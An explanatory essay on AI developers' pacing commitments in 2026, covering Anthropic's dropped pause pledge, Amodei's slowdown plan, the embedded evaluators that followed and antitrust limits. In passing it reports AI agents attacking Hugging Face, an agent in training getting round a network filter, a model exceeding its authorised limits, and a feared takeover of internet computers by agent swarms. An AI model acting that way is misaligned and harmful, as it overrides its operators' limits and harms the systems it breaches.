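Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

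The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. For example, the research organisation RAND thought that stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from the national security community.

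The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three promises that depend on what rivals do.

| Company | Condition | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may weaken its own safeguards, within limits |
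| Anthropic, 2026 | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
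| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the temptation to release is greatest. If Anthropic had four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of showing that it was careful, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether the evidence was strong enough. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

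PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the old pledge as central to the company's identity. Dropping it was defensible if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because Anthropic is then right that pausing alone would achieve little. But if they are in a stag hunt, the pledge was one of the few reasons a rival had to expect caution from anyone else, and withdrawing it made a joint delay less likely. Anthropic's own account gives some support to the stag hunt view, since it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, though nobody had promised Anthropic that they would.

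### The pauses of 2026

Both companies later stopped some of their work without any agreement. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause in training models for deployment had lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

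OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in training got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

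A company will therefore sometimes delay alone when the next accident is likely to be its own. Another break-in would have brought OpenAI lawsuits and angry customers, so waiting may have been better for it than going ahead. But the August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A company that stops for two weeks to repair its test environments gives up much less than one that stops for a year to let safety research catch up.

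### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay about the longer kind of delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It links to an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and uses the same phrase for his own plan. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the essay followed the departure of researchers who had publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence.

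Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over computers across the internet. He wanted every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

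He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, regardless of what others did, partly returning to the kind of promise it had dropped in February.

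According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

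Zuckerberg's example is relevant because a company that can hold back its own unsafe model does not need a treaty with its competitors. But it addresses only part of Amodei's argument. Amodei was worried about the speed of the whole industry, which Meta cannot reduce much by delaying one model. If Meta stayed out of an agreement among the other companies, they would also lose customers to Meta while they waited, which would weaken the agreement.

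Critics of the essay focused on who would benefit and who would decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers.

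A limit on progress could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit began. But a company that only wanted a cartel would have less reason to invite regulation, and the article also quotes Amodei as saying that the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier developers, because that would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

### What the companies had done by December

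On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit. The accord encourages developers to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI, so Meta could sign it without changing its position on a slowdown.

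Anthropic has gone furthest in letting evaluators in. In October it gave six researchers from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called this a real step but said that six people could not audit a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that other developers would do the same.

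Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the developer. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the work. An evaluator in this position could lose its other business with the developer, as well as the evaluation contract, by publishing an unwelcome finding.

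OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may have access to the company's files but learn little from the people who know which files matter.

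On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators receive selected resources rather than the access an employee would have. OpenAI said it was carrying out its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

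Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

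The companies have not announced any joint limit on the pace of development, and one of them has sped up. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR made the estimate under a separate arrangement that began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic removed much of the explanation from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The racing model gives some support to the second reason, but the redactions also make METR's conclusions harder to check.

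The finding affects Anthropic's two promises to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could double the rate of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR measured the speed-up against a later period, so the two comparisons do not match exactly. If Cotra is right, Anthropic may have to delay, but only if it also has a clear lead or good evidence that all its competitors are careful. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

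### Antitrust law

American competition law makes the second step of Amodei's plan difficult. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, in which case the safety argument would probably not make it legal.

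The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by pointing to the Hugging Face attack, but they would be making much the same argument.

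Companies can reduce the legal risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research, which lets each company set its own timetable. A company can also admit evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection but would help only in part. The legally safest measures are therefore the ones that least change what a company gains by releasing alone.

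Developers had raised the problem well before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Amodei went further in his essay, suggesting government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a pause must be collective and verifiable to be effective, and that it might violate antitrust law before the companies had even agreed on how to verify it.

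Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. A narrow waiver could reduce this danger by limiting the talks to specified safety measures and requiring an official in the room and a public record.

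The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, do not appear to have said how they would treat a pacing agreement. In comments on possible guidance for collaborations between competitors, the International Center for Law & Economics asked them to restore a general safe harbour for collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. That would hardly help the leading AI developers, whose combined share is almost certainly much larger.

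### What happens to criticism when rivals cooperate

A joint slowdown would remove the penalty for slowing down alone. It would also give each company a new reason to watch the others and criticise any that cheated, because it would be losing money by keeping its own promise. If the agreement allowed one large training run every six months and a company secretly started a second in that time, its competitors would want to expose it.

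The developers would have much less reason to say that the limit itself was too loose. All of them would earn more under a loose limit, and a company that criticized a standard it had helped write would embarrass itself as well as the others. If they also adopted common safety tests, as Amodei proposed, a fault in the tests would affect every developer at once.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing criticism, but they are few and have ties to the industry. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This does not show that METR is biased, and its November report was unflattering to Anthropic. OpenAI's use of four evaluators is a sensible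 precaution, especially since they work differently. For instance, Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model, while Apollo studies whether a model could secretly work against its developer.

A limit set by Congress would avoid some of these difficulties. It could penalise a company for releasing too early, as the fine does in the two-firm game, and the companies would not need to negotiate it with one another. They would still lobby for a loose limit, but unions, researchers and the public could argue for a stricter one. Amodei called regulation the most effective way to slow the industry, yet the draft bill Anthropic was showing to Congress a month later did not limit the pace of development.
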